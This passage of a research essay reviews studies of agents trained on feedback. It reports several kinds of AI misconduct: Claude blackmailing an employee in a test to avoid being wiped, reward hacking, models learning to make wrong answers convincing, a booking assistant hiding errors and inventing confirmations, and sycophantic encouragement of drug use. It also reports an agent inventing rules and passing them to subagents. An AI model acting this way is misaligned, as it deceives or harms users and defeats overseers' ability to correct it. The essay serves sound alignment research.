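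In this method, the stronger model determines where a rule applies. For a preference about emojis, a mistake does little harm. For a safety rule, the same training could preserve a dangerous habit if the stronger model failed to identify a request to speed up a report as one that might involve deleting files. An evaluator with only a partial view needs the rule to extend somewhat beyond the obvious cases.

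Mistral-7B is far weaker than current models, but over-applied rules remain a problem. Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude*, a Vietnamese news article, reports complaints that Claude was sabotaging users' work. The founder of a matchmaking company said that Claude had invented an ethical rule for itself and passed it on to its subagents. Edwin Arbus, a spokesman for Anthropic, denied any sabotage and called the behaviour over-caution. He said that on long tasks Claude holds too tightly to rules it has set for itself, and that the company sees this in its internal work too. These rules came from the model rather than from a user's comment, but they still show that an agent can misjudge what people want by being too cautious, an error that users at least tend to notice.

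### Why safe behaviour transfers less well than skill

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that safety may be inherently harder to carry over to new tasks than the ability to do them. In their account, how to do a task depends on the task in a fairly simple way, but how to do it safely depends on the task in a more complicated way.

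If a drone is flying to a target and the target moves a metre, the direct route hardly changes. But if a forbidden zone lies in between, moving the target a metre may change whether the drone should pass the zone on the left or the right. An agent that has learned from a limited number of targets can interpolate between direct routes, but will go wrong where the safe route switches sides.

Their theorem makes this precise for a simple control problem, in which an agent steers a system whose next state depends linearly on its current state and the agent's action. The task is a set of penalties for different states. The unsafe controller is optimal when disturbances are random in the ordinary way, and the safe one is optimal against the worst disturbances within a limit. The theorem involves the Lipschitz constant for each type of controller, which is the most the best controller can change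 relative to a change in the task. A higher constant generally makes a relationship harder to learn from examples.

Under certain technical conditions, the constant for safe control, which measures how sensitive it is to the task, is at least a certain multiple of the constant for unsafe control. If the other quantities in the formula equal 1, that multiple is 1/(6a), where a measures how strongly the system's present state carries over into the next. For a = 0.05, safe control is at least 3.3 times as sensitive to the task as unsafe control. For a = 0.2, the multiple is only 0.83, so the theorem no longer guarantees that safe control is more sensitive. In simulations, safe control was consistently more sensitive, even when the conditions did not hold.

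Slutzky and colleagues then trained agents to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. One experiment used a simulated quadcopter, a four-rotor drone. Another used a language model agent in a customer database, doing tasks such as creating an account for a named client. In the database, the safe teacher notified the user before saving personal information and warned about invalid email addresses. The table gives the average distance between the agent's actions and its teacher's. The two settings use different scales, so only figures within a setting are comparable.

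| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Quadcopter | Avoids forbidden zones | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Quadcopter | Withstands disturbances | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| Customer database | Ignores safety | 15.77 | 16.93 |
| Customer database | Follows safety requirements | 16.48 | 25.94 |

In the database, the agent copied both teachers about equally well on the tasks it had practised. On new tasks, its error rose by 7% when copying the unsafe teacher and by 57% when copying the safe one.

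This obstacle differs from partial observability, because the teacher demonstrated the safe behaviour openly and the agent still failed to carry it over. An evaluator who sees everything on 100 tasks may therefore produce an agent that is skilled on the next task but less reliably safe. However, the language model in the experiment had only a billion parameters and learned only by imitation. Slutzky and colleagues did not test written rules or explanations, and they measured distance from the teacher rather than harm. They suggest looking for representations of tasks and safety requirements that make the relationship between them simpler. An explanation of why an action is harmful might be one such representation, since "this file is the only copy" can apply to both a sales report and a medical archive.

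### Training on reasons

Anthropic has tested explanations on much larger models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) started from Claude models that took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas. In one scenario, Claude is working as an email agent when it learns that an employee who is having an affair is about to wipe it. Some models blackmailed the employee. The starting model misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three such tests, which covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

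The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, but this reduced misbehaviour only to 15%. They then generated new responses to such scenarios with extra instructions that led the assistant to discuss its ethics and values, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant refused the harmful action in both sets of examples, but training on the new responses reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. Enlarging the dataset to about 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

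A dataset of 3 million tokens did equally well, though its material was much less like the test. In its conversations, a user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the assistant has no harmful action to refuse. The model trained on this advice also did better on a broader automated audit than models trained on scenarios like the test. The quality of the explanations mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the rate was 19%.

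In another experiment, researchers taught a model the constitution through documents and fictional stories about AI systems that behave well, and its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In separate runs, the benefits of training on constitutional documents persisted through further reinforcement learning.

These results are the best evidence that words can affect a model's behavior in situations no evaluator has observed. They are also consistent with one point made by Slutzky and colleagues, that demonstrations of safe actions carry over poorly to new situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained directly on scenarios resembling the test, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those scenarios.

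The evidence is weaker for harms like those in the sales report. A model that has learned to reason about ethics is likely to do so when it has a chance to blackmail someone, because the ethical problem is obvious, but nothing about clearing disk space prompts that reasoning. The training also didn't have to compete with a reward for doing harm. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack when its training encourages this, which is when premise 4 predicts that harm will grow.

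What a model learns from a correction also depends on its earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about the principles the models were meant to follow, then gave them the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on the documents. The same comment may therefore teach one model to protect backups and another only to please the manager.

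Lindsey (2026), whose team at Anthropic studies the internal workings of Claude models, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The post appeared seven months after the work on teaching reasons. Kutasov and colleagues had themselves found a sign of this narrowness in an older model, which misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Teaching reasons generalises better than teaching examples, but an evaluator cannot rely on it to cover every unseen case.

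### Where an AI critic can help

An AI critic is a model that writes comments on another model's output, either for a human evaluator or directly for training. When an evaluator can't write a rule for everything, a critic might check things the evaluator does not.

Critics are also limited by the information they are given. Suppose the sales report lists the regional figures below the total. A critic can quickly add them up and find that the total is 3% too high, an error visible in the report. But the report contains no trace of the deleted backup, so a critic that reads only the report will miss the deletion, no matter how capable it is. To catch it, the critic needs access to the command log or the disk.

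Early experiments on critics mostly concerned visible errors. Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to criticise summaries of short texts. People who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone, including flaws that other people had planted in deliberately misleading summaries. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the experiments suggested that even they left relevant knowledge out.

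McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model called CriticGPT to critique code, partly using programs into which people had inserted bugs. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the model critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated as flawless.

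CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Such false alarms waste the evaluator's attention, which a critic is meant to save. If an agent takes 1,000 steps and 50 are faulty, a critic that catches 80% of the faults and wrongly flags 10% of the sound steps raises 135 alarms, of which only 40 are real. An evaluator who gets used to false alarms may dismiss the one about the backup. McAleese and colleagues found that people working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

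Debate can also help an evaluator who cannot see the source material. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two language models argue for different answers to a question about a story. Both models could read the story, but the judge could not. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. Language-model judges were right 76% of the time with a debate and 48% without either.

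The debaters could quote from the story, and a tool marked which quotations were genuine. A judge with no other access to the story could therefore learn facts from it and rely on at least the marked quotations. Similarly, two critics of an office agent could read its command log and quote lines that a program checks against the original. One of them would then have a reason to point out the deletion. If neither critic could read the log, the debate could not reveal the deletion.

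### Critics for agents

In more recent work, Tayal and colleagues describe critics that base their comments on what an agent's tools return, such as execution traces, test results, search results and replies from other software. This evidence does not depend on the agent's account of its own work. A critic can still misread it, for instance by blaming the wrong part of the program after an accurate error report. The approach also needs a reliable check. Tests can show that a program runs, but many office tasks have no test for whether the agent left everything else in order.

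Li, Liu and colleagues built a monitor for deceptive agents that goes further in this direction because it reads the agent's full run. Its advantage over the manager comes at least as much from this access as from any greater skill.

Adding more critics helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of five critics misses a given flaw 30% of the time. If their misses are independent, all five miss it about 0.2% of the time. If they share the same blind spot, all five miss it 30% of the time, and their agreement makes the work look safer than it is. Tayal and colleagues report that debate between models with the same biases tends to produce redundant agreement, and that current debate methods do not consistently beat simpler single-agent methods.

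When Kutasov and colleagues filtered training examples with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF, the result was even worse than with a language model that simply checked whether the assistant had refused the harmful action. They believe that the preference model, like Claude at the time, had a poor sense of appropriate behaviour in those scenarios. A developer who relied on its scores would not have seen the problem, because the evaluator and the agent shared the same error.

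An agent can also persuade a critic. In the debate experiment, language model judges chose the wrong answer in 24% of cases, even with an opponent pointing out mistakes. A critic that reads an agent's summary without an opponent has less protection. If developers then train the agent on that critic's verdicts, the four premises apply with the critic in the manager's place, and the agent moves towards whatever the critic approves of. Critics that read tool outputs are harder to mislead, because the agent has less control over those outputs than over its own summary.

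When an agent keeps feedback in memory, a mistake in a critic's comment can also affect later tasks. Tayal and colleagues warn that outdated notes can mislead an agent and that attackers can plant false ones.

Critics often read a model's written reasoning to find out why it acted as it did, but this reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Even a more skilled critic can't recover reasoning that the model never wrote down, so Lindsey's team is working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity, which would give evaluators a new kind of observation.

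Such a monitor might reveal that an agent deleted the folder knowing it was a backup. It would find no similar sign with the refunds if the agent never realised that staff enter them late. A critic could still uncover that harm by asking the staff how they record refunds, or by comparing the running total with the accounts some months later.

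## Experiments with human judges: do models learn to make wrong answers convincing?

An early experiment in training on human approval produced a convincing error. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how people trained simulated robots by repeatedly choosing the better of two short video clips. About 900 of these choices taught one robot to do a backflip. The robot hand that Lang and Forré discuss comes from the same work. It learned to move between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp, which fooled the evaluators. The developers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth.

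Anyone who looked at the hand from the side could see that it held nothing, but a wrong argument or a faulty program can't be checked that way. Researchers who want to know whether approval has drifted away from correctness therefore need tasks with known answers. In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) concluded that ordinary RLHF can teach language models to make wrong answers convincing. Three other researchers later examined the code and found that, in one of the two tasks, training had left out the text that anyone would need to tell right answers from wrong ones.

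### How the experiment worked

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. R* is what the developers really want, here a correct answer. R-human is the verdict of a person with limited time. Training uses R-train, an automatic stand-in for that person, such as a reward model.

Training raises R-train, and models often exploit such a stand-in in ways that any reader would notice, for example by writing a barely readable summary that scores well. Wen and colleagues expected a worse problem, in which models learn to mislead people. If R-train has the same weaknesses as the people it imitates, a model that exploits them should also convince people who took no part in the training. Wen and colleagues call this *unintended sophistry* because nobody asks the model to mislead. Earlier studies of misleading models had mostly used prompts, training examples or rewards that encouraged the behaviour.

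The first task was reading comprehension, with questions from the QuALITY dataset about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and wrote an argument for its choice. The second task was programming, with problems from the APPS dataset. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, an average of 34 tests.

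The researchers trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programming, first by imitation and then with reinforcement learning. For reading, they tried two versions of R-train. The task-specific version learned from people's verdicts on arguments about such questions. The general version learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users submit a request and choose between two models' answers.

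The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they ran a pilot study of how people check code. The judges wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. R-train for programming therefore gave full marks to any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, defined as the two that the most programs from the starting model passed. This crude rule had a correlation of 0.59 with the judges' verdicts, compared with 0.49 for true correctness and 0.63 between two judges.

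Thirty-five people recruited online, many of them teachers, writers and editors, judged the reading answers. They had three minutes for each and could consult the passage. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run the code on their own tests. For each task, the judges assessed outputs for the same 250 questions from the model before and after reinforcement learning. They didn't know which model had written an output, never saw the same question twice, and were paid more for correct verdicts. An output counted as approved if the judge put its chance of being correct above 50%.

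### Approval without correctness

Approval rose in all three versions of the experiment, while correctness barely improved. The judges also made more mistakes.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
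| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that judges accept as correct, rose after training by about 24 percentage points on reading and 18 on programming. Out of 100 wrong programs, the judges would have accepted about 30 before training and 48 after it. Wen and colleagues calculated the rate only from questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase can't come from the trained model failing on different questions.

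With the task-specific reward, the judges' error rate reached 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. The judges also seem to have rejected more of the right answers. If about half of the answers were wrong, the 24-point increase in the false positive rate would by itself have raised approval by 12 points, but approval rose by only 6.

The error rate rose for 71% and 76% of the individual judges on the two reading versions and for 90% on programming, so the result doesn't come from just a few gullible judges. The statistical evidence is weaker for programming (p = 0.049) than for reading (p = 0.003), since only ten people judged the programs. The judges spent at least as much time on the trained model's answers, so laziness doesn't explain the result either. On reading, they used their full three minutes both before and after the model's training. On programming, they spent slightly longer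 on the trained model's code (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on R* itself, rewarding them only for being right, and had people judge a random 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose this time. Approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased far less than under R-train. On the reading task, judges often chose "unsure" because nothing had trained the model to explain itself well. On the programming task, they became more confident and better calibrated. This control suggests that the reward caused the damage, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

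### What misled the judges

The judges' written explanations give some idea of how the trained models persuaded them. On the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after training, but before training its inventions were sometimes nonsensical or unrelated to its answer. When asked about the effects of moving research funds to open-access journals, the trained model defended the wrong answer with made-up quotations full of figures about national economies. The judge wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

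The earlier model might begin by defending answer A and end by defending B, which revealed the error. The trained model stuck to its choice, picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support it, and made subtler mistakes about cause and effect.

Wrong programs from the earlier model typically failed the first test that a judge wrote, while those from the trained model could pass all three to five, although the judges' tests had played no part in training. For one problem, the judge accepted the trained model's program, which passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, but rejected the earlier model's, which passed 58.3%. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. Judges who couldn't follow the logic relied on their own tests, which these programs could pass. Some judges looked first for common mistakes,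 such as reading past the end of a list, and the trained model made fewer of these.

Training on two easy tests is enough to explain most of this. A program that handles simple inputs but fails on large or unusual ones passes both tests, and people who check it with simple inputs also judge it correct. This can happen without the model having any representation of a human judge.

Wen and colleagues then tried to detect wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Other researchers had built such a probe for a model they had deliberately trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. That probe scored 99.3% on a measure where 50% is guessing and 100% means it ranks every flawed program as more suspicious than every sound one. A similar but improved probe did little better than guessing on the model trained with R-train.

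This failure is limited evidence, because the probe learned from simple yes-or-no statements about whether the model was a helpful AI and then had to recognise faulty code. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study of invented references, treats a similar near-chance result as a failure to transfer from one task to another. A different probe might find a signal in the model, or there may be none to find if the model didn't know that its program was wrong.

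### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to extend the experiment and ended up disputing it. They reran the reading task with the original code and the general reward, and at first got the same pattern, with the reward rising during training while accuracy fell a little. But their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B depending on the model, in about 98% of answers. The earlier model in the published code already answered B 88.5% of the time.

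The cause was in the code, which cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before giving it to the model that had to answer the question. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked enough information to settle the question, so the answering model had little choice but to guess.

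The reward model had even less information. It received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but none of the story, so it couldn't check any quotations. As in Lang and colleagues' theory, it had to give a right answer and a wrong one the same score if their arguments were equally good.

Chandna and colleagues say that the paper doesn't mention these choices. An appendix does list the inputs for each stage of training, and the reward model's list omits the story. But the list for the model being trained also omits it, even though that model saw a shortened version, so a reader could easily have assumed the lists were abbreviated.

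The critics then repaired the reading task by giving the full story to both the model and the reward model. Because Llama 2 can process only 4,096 tokens, they replaced it with Llama-3.1-8B. They also changed the prompts so that the model reasoned before giving its answer, where the original had asked for the answer first and the argument afterwards. Accuracy rose from 49% to about 72% during training, whereas in the original it fell from about 52% to 50%. The reward rose along with accuracy, and the reward hacking disappeared.

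### A run that complicates both accounts

The repair changed several things at once. To separate their effects, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but again gave the model shortened stories and the reward model no story.

| Model and prompts | Access to the story | Accuracy after training | Did reward rise while accuracy fell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Shortened or withheld | About 50% | Yes |
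| New | Full | About 72% | No |
| New | Shortened or withheld | Near chance | No |

The second and third rows differ only in access to the story, so that access accounts for nearly all of the gain in accuracy. The first and third rows have the same restricted access, yet reward hacking appears only in the first. So the missing text wasn't sufficient to cause it, and something about the older model or the original prompts also mattered. This is hard to reconcile with the critics' own summary, which attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing text. The critics didn't test the new model and the new prompts separately, and they couldn't test the original model with full access because most full stories are too long for it.

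Their new prompt for the reward model may explain part of the third row. It describes marks that distinguish quotations found in the story from invented ones, and includes an instruction to distrust the invented ones. If those marks stayed in place when the stories were missing, the reward model still had a little access to the facts, and fabricating evidence would no longer have increased the reward.

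Chandna and colleagues count a run as reward hacking if the reward rises and accuracy falls. But Wen and colleagues reported that human judges' approval rose while correctness stayed about the same. A run in which the arguments became more persuasive while accuracy remained near chance would match that finding, yet still count as free of reward hacking in the third row.

Only human judges could settle this, and the critics didn't use any. They argue that a model has to exploit its reward model before it can exploit people in the same way, so the human result has no basis without reward hacking. That is plausible, since Wen and colleagues proposed the same mechanism. But a model can become more accurate while its remaining errors become more convincing. Suppose the false positive rate still rose from 47% to 70% in the repaired experiment, while the share of wrong answers fell from 51% to 28%.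 People would then accept wrong answers in about 20% of all cases, down from 24%. Users would be slightly better off overall, but the remaining errors would be harder to catch.

The critics also had a small budget. Each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days, and the critics repaired only one of the three versions of the experiment.

### The original authors' reply

Wen and colleagues stand by their claim and say that the missing story was part of the design. A person with a few minutes can't check a long source, so a reward model without the source stands in for that person. They did not prompt the model to deceive, train it on deceptive examples or reward deception as such. They also consider the reward model different enough from real judges that fooling the judges still counts as unintended. They add that popular training software commonly cuts inputs short, and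 that the leading AI companies may be able to afford long inputs but many others can't.

The point about time is fair. A story of 5,000 tokens has about 3,750 words and takes 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so someone with three minutes can read only a fifth of it. That person can still look up a suspicious quotation, as the judges in the experiment could and the reward model could not. The paper also cites the debate experiment by Khan and colleagues, in which the judges couldn't read the story either. But those judges could rely on an opposing debater and marked quotations.

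This reply does not justify shortening the story for the model that answers the question. Evaluators are often hurried, but an agent has usually read the document it is writing about. In the original reading task, the model usually could not do well honestly. In the repaired run, it could, and the reward model could detect when it did. Training then made the model more accurate.

The authors now describe the study as a *model organism*, a system that researchers build with a known fault to observe the consequences. The paper itself presented its method as a standard RLHF pipeline, and readers took it as evidence of what ordinary training does. The reading experiment still shows that a model trained by an evaluator with no access to the facts can learn to persuade people who have access but little time. It does not estimate how often this happens when developers give the model and the reward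 model the material they need.

A busy evaluator reads only part of a story, but the original reward model received none of it and the repaired one received all of it. Giving a reward model a random fifth of each story would be more realistic, but nobody appears to have published that experiment or a rerun of the human study with full stories.

### The programming result

The programming result has held up better, though nobody has retested it. The experiment's code truncated the problem description in about a third of cases and limited each program to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that these limits may have led the model to write dense code that people find hard to read, but they would be somewhat surprised if the limits explained most of the effect.

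The control with R* supports their caution. It probably ran under the same limits, but the judges became better calibrated when the model trained on all the tests and worse when it trained on two easy ones. The two cases differed in how much of the program's behaviour the reward covered. The gap in the reward was also realistic, because the researchers had copied it from how people checked programs in the pilot.

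Its weakness is that the researchers wrote the rule by hand. A reward model trained on thousands of human verdicts might have picked up signs of quality that two easy tests miss. Companies that train coding models can also run far more tests than a student writes in ten minutes. The result therefore applies best to work that people check with a few simple examples, as many users still do with code that an agent wrote.

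### Evidence from other experiments

A model's work can also become harder for people to judge when the model hasn't been rewarded for approval. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct solutions. Its solutions became longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and were largely unintelligible late in training. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at telling whether the solutions were valid. So part of the rise in the judges' error rate in any such study may come from training for performance, though that part was small in Wen and colleagues' control.

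Kirchner and colleagues also tested whether tricks learned against an automatic judge work on people, as the argument about sophistry assumes. They trained a model in a "sneaky" role to write wrong solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, would accept. As they retrained the verifier after each round, the sneaky solutions developed fewer and subtler flaws. The contractors also became worse at judging them, though the researchers warn that this part was a pilot with possible design flaws. In a "helpful" role, the same model was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and these became easier for the contractors to judge. Training against an automatic judge can thus make solutions easier or harder for people to judge, depending on whether the reward requires correctness.

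The closest thing to a later replication is *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which used models that their developers had trained and released for general use. The study compared successive training stages of two open models, Tulu 3.1 and OLMo 2, and tested whether the model's explanations at each stage helped a reader tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The readers were three AI models, whose judgments agreed moderately with those of 19 students on 40 mathematics questions.

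One of their measures is similar to the false positive rate. Among wrong answers that a reader accepted before seeing the explanation, it is the share that the reader rejected after seeing it. On grade-school mathematics, this share fell from 71.7% to 60.2% for Tulu when its developers trained it on preferences between answers, so readers went from missing 28% of these errors to missing 40%. The readers could see the question, so this result doesn't share the flaw in the reading experiment.

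This evidence is limited. Zhu and colleagues drew 200 questions from each dataset, and only a fraction of the answers fall into this group. The wrong answers before and after preference training may also come from different questions, which could make the remaining ones harder to spot. But the result is in the same direction as Wen and colleagues' result, and it comes from models that weren't built to demonstrate the problem. Zhu and colleagues also found that more accurate models tended to do worse on error verifiability, their overall measure of how well explanations help readers judge answers.

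### Annotators and users

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in deployed systems. But they think those cases came from optimising for users' reactions, which they consider importantly different from the standard practice of paying annotators to rate outputs.

The distinction is reasonable. A company can train its annotators, give them sources and time, check their work and dismiss the careless ones. Users react to whatever they notice, and many ask because they don't know the answer. Experiments with simulated users have directly tested training on user approval.

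Wen and colleagues' reading task included both kinds of feedback. The general reward came from users of Chatbot Arena, and the task-specific one from evaluators who were told to do their best and had no time limit. The false positive rate rose by almost the same amount under both, 23.5 and 24.1 points respectively. This doesn't refute the critics, because withholding the story from the reward model removed most of the advantage that careful evaluators might have had. But it suggests that hiring careful people achieves little if the reward model doesn't have the information they used to reach their verdicts.

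The distinction is also less clear for agents. Cursor trains its coding model partly on users' reactions, and the manager who comments on the sales report is a user too. An annotator rating a run of several hundred steps may have no more time per step than the manager has.

### Seeing the evidence and understanding it

The dispute over the reading task supports the view that what an evaluator can see strongly influences what a model learns. With the new model and prompts, accuracy was near chance without access to the story and about 72% with it. The white lines in the robot hand's scene worked the same way. In both cases, the developers changed the evidence but kept the same goal.

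But access to the evidence isn't always enough. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on difficult mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the only source of reward. This judge read each problem and the full written solution, but not the model's private reasoning, and could solve about two thirds of such problems itself. The reward kept rising during training, while accuracy peaked at about 73% and then fell. The judge's verdicts became steadily less reliable because the model was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Reward hacking happened faster with an even weaker judge, and having a second model argue against each solution reduced it.

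That judge was an AI system, so the result doesn't show how people would have done. It does show that errors can become more convincing even when the evaluator sees the whole problem and solution, simply because the evaluator is weaker than the model it judges. The reading experiment couldn't test the effect of the evaluator's skill, because its reward model never received the story and couldn't have checked it at any skill level.

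Zhu and colleagues tried several ways of making errors easier to notice after training. Rewriting an explanation in numbered steps, simpler words or a more professional style had no consistent effect. Comparing a mathematics answer with other attempts at the same problem and pointing out where they disagreed did help. So did having a stronger model check each claim in the answer to a factual question and mark the false ones. Both methods gave the reader information that the original explanation didn't contain.

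## Experiments with simulated users and audiences

To test directly what a model learns from users' reactions, researchers would have to release it to the public, retrain it on people's ratings and repeat this many times. That is expensive, and hard to justify when the conversations are about drugs or gambling. Most researchers have therefore used language models to play the users. This lets them control what a simulated user sees and likes, and test whether a certain kind of approval is enough to teach a model a harmful habit. These experiments can't measure how often real people give that kind of approval.

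### Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down

The most detailed experiment of this type comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and repeated the following loop:

1. The model talks to many simulated users.
2. A second language model takes the user's point of view and rates each reply from 1 to 10.
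3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. A training algorithm makes replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second group less likely.

The algorithm, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), learns from single examples marked good or bad. This suits user feedback, because users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down have usually seen only one answer. Better-rated behaviour arose only through random variation in the model's replies, yet harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued.

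The researchers built four settings and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write about 128,000 opening situations for them, so the model never saw the same one twice.

| Setting | The user's situation | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Feels a harmful urge, such as gambling or taking drugs | Support for the urge | To encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a flight, hotel, table or event ticket | No mention of errors | To hide failed attempts |
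| Advice | Is unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking | A good experience after trying it | To play down the risks |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals their views | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

Only the booking setting hides an event from the user. In the advice setting, the harm would come after the rating. In the therapy and politics settings, users read the whole reply and like it, although an outsider could often see at once that it was harmful. Those results are therefore evidence about sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

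### The booking assistant

In one example from the booking setting, a user wants to surprise their parents with tickets to the musical *Hamilton*. The assistant asks for the date and theatre, which the user supplies. The assistant then calls a search tool, which returns an error because the database connection failed. The user sees only the assistant's next message, not the tool call or the error.

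Simulated users tended to give the assistant low ratings when it mentioned the booking error. During training, the model learned three ways to avoid these ratings. Sometimes it said the booking had gone through and made up details. Sometimes it cast doubt on the plan, such as by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. It also sometimes carried on as if it had never tried to book, and asked for more information.

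This resembles the software installation example in Lang and colleagues' theory, where an agent gains approval by hiding failures from an evaluator with a partial view. The second tactic is harder to catch than the first, because a user with a false confirmation will find out at the theatre, while a user who has been talked out of the trip may never learn that the booking system was down.

The prompts made these habits easy to learn. The researchers told the assistant that users couldn't see error messages and wouldn't know about an error unless the assistant mentioned it, so it didn't have to discover this for itself. They also decided in advance that honesty about errors would lower its ratings, by including the line "The user doesn't like errors" in the rating model's instructions. But the assistant's instructions also required it to give ticket details only after a successful tool call,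 so when it invented them, it was breaking an explicit rule to get a better rating.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a booking tool that always fails is unrealistic. The conversations were also very short, so no simulated user came back to complain. In a real service, complaints could counteract the incentive if the developer traced each one to the reply that caused it and used that feedback in training.

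### Finding the users who reward harm

Nearly everyone plausibly dislikes a failed booking, but many people who ask a chatbot about their gambling want help to stop. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the users in the therapy setting into two groups. The rating model gave higher ratings to replies that supported the harmful behaviour for one group, which they call "gameable", and to replies that discouraged it for the other. The assistant could read short notes about each user, which for gameable users described traits such as being easily convinced by the chatbot.

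Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while treating nearly everyone else appropriately. In an example from a run in which 10% were gameable, a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days asked whether a small dose would help him get through the week. The model told him to take it when notes about him described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, but when they described him as open to other ways of handling stress, it urged him not to and suggested exercise or meditation.

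Lambert's formula for the policy that training would eventually reach helps explain why such a small group is enough. The formula applies separately to each request, and here the request includes the notes about the user. The proportion of gameable users doesn't appear in the formula. A smaller group gives the model fewer examples to learn from, which can slow training, but it doesn't change what earns the most approval within that group.

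The proportion of gameable users does matter if the model can't tell them apart from other users. Suppose encouraging a harmful urge gains three rating points with a gameable user and loses three with anyone else. If 2% of users are gameable and the model has no other information, encouragement lowers the expected rating. But suppose the model detects a cue that 90% of gameable users show, compared with 1% of the others. A user who shows the cue has a 65% chance of being gameable, so encouraging them raises the expected rating.

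The cue doesn't have to be related to vulnerability. In one test, half the users were gameable, and the only cue distinguishing them from the others was their favourite colour. The model learned to encourage harm in users who liked red, and learned this faster than with descriptions of gullible users. In another test, the opening messages were identical, so the model had to infer from the rest of the conversation who was gameable. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users.

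Paid annotators have an advantage here because a model usually knows nothing about the one who will rate its answer. It can learn to exploit weaknesses that annotators share, but not those particular to one person. The advantage shrinks when annotators chat with the model before rating it, since they may reveal something about themselves.

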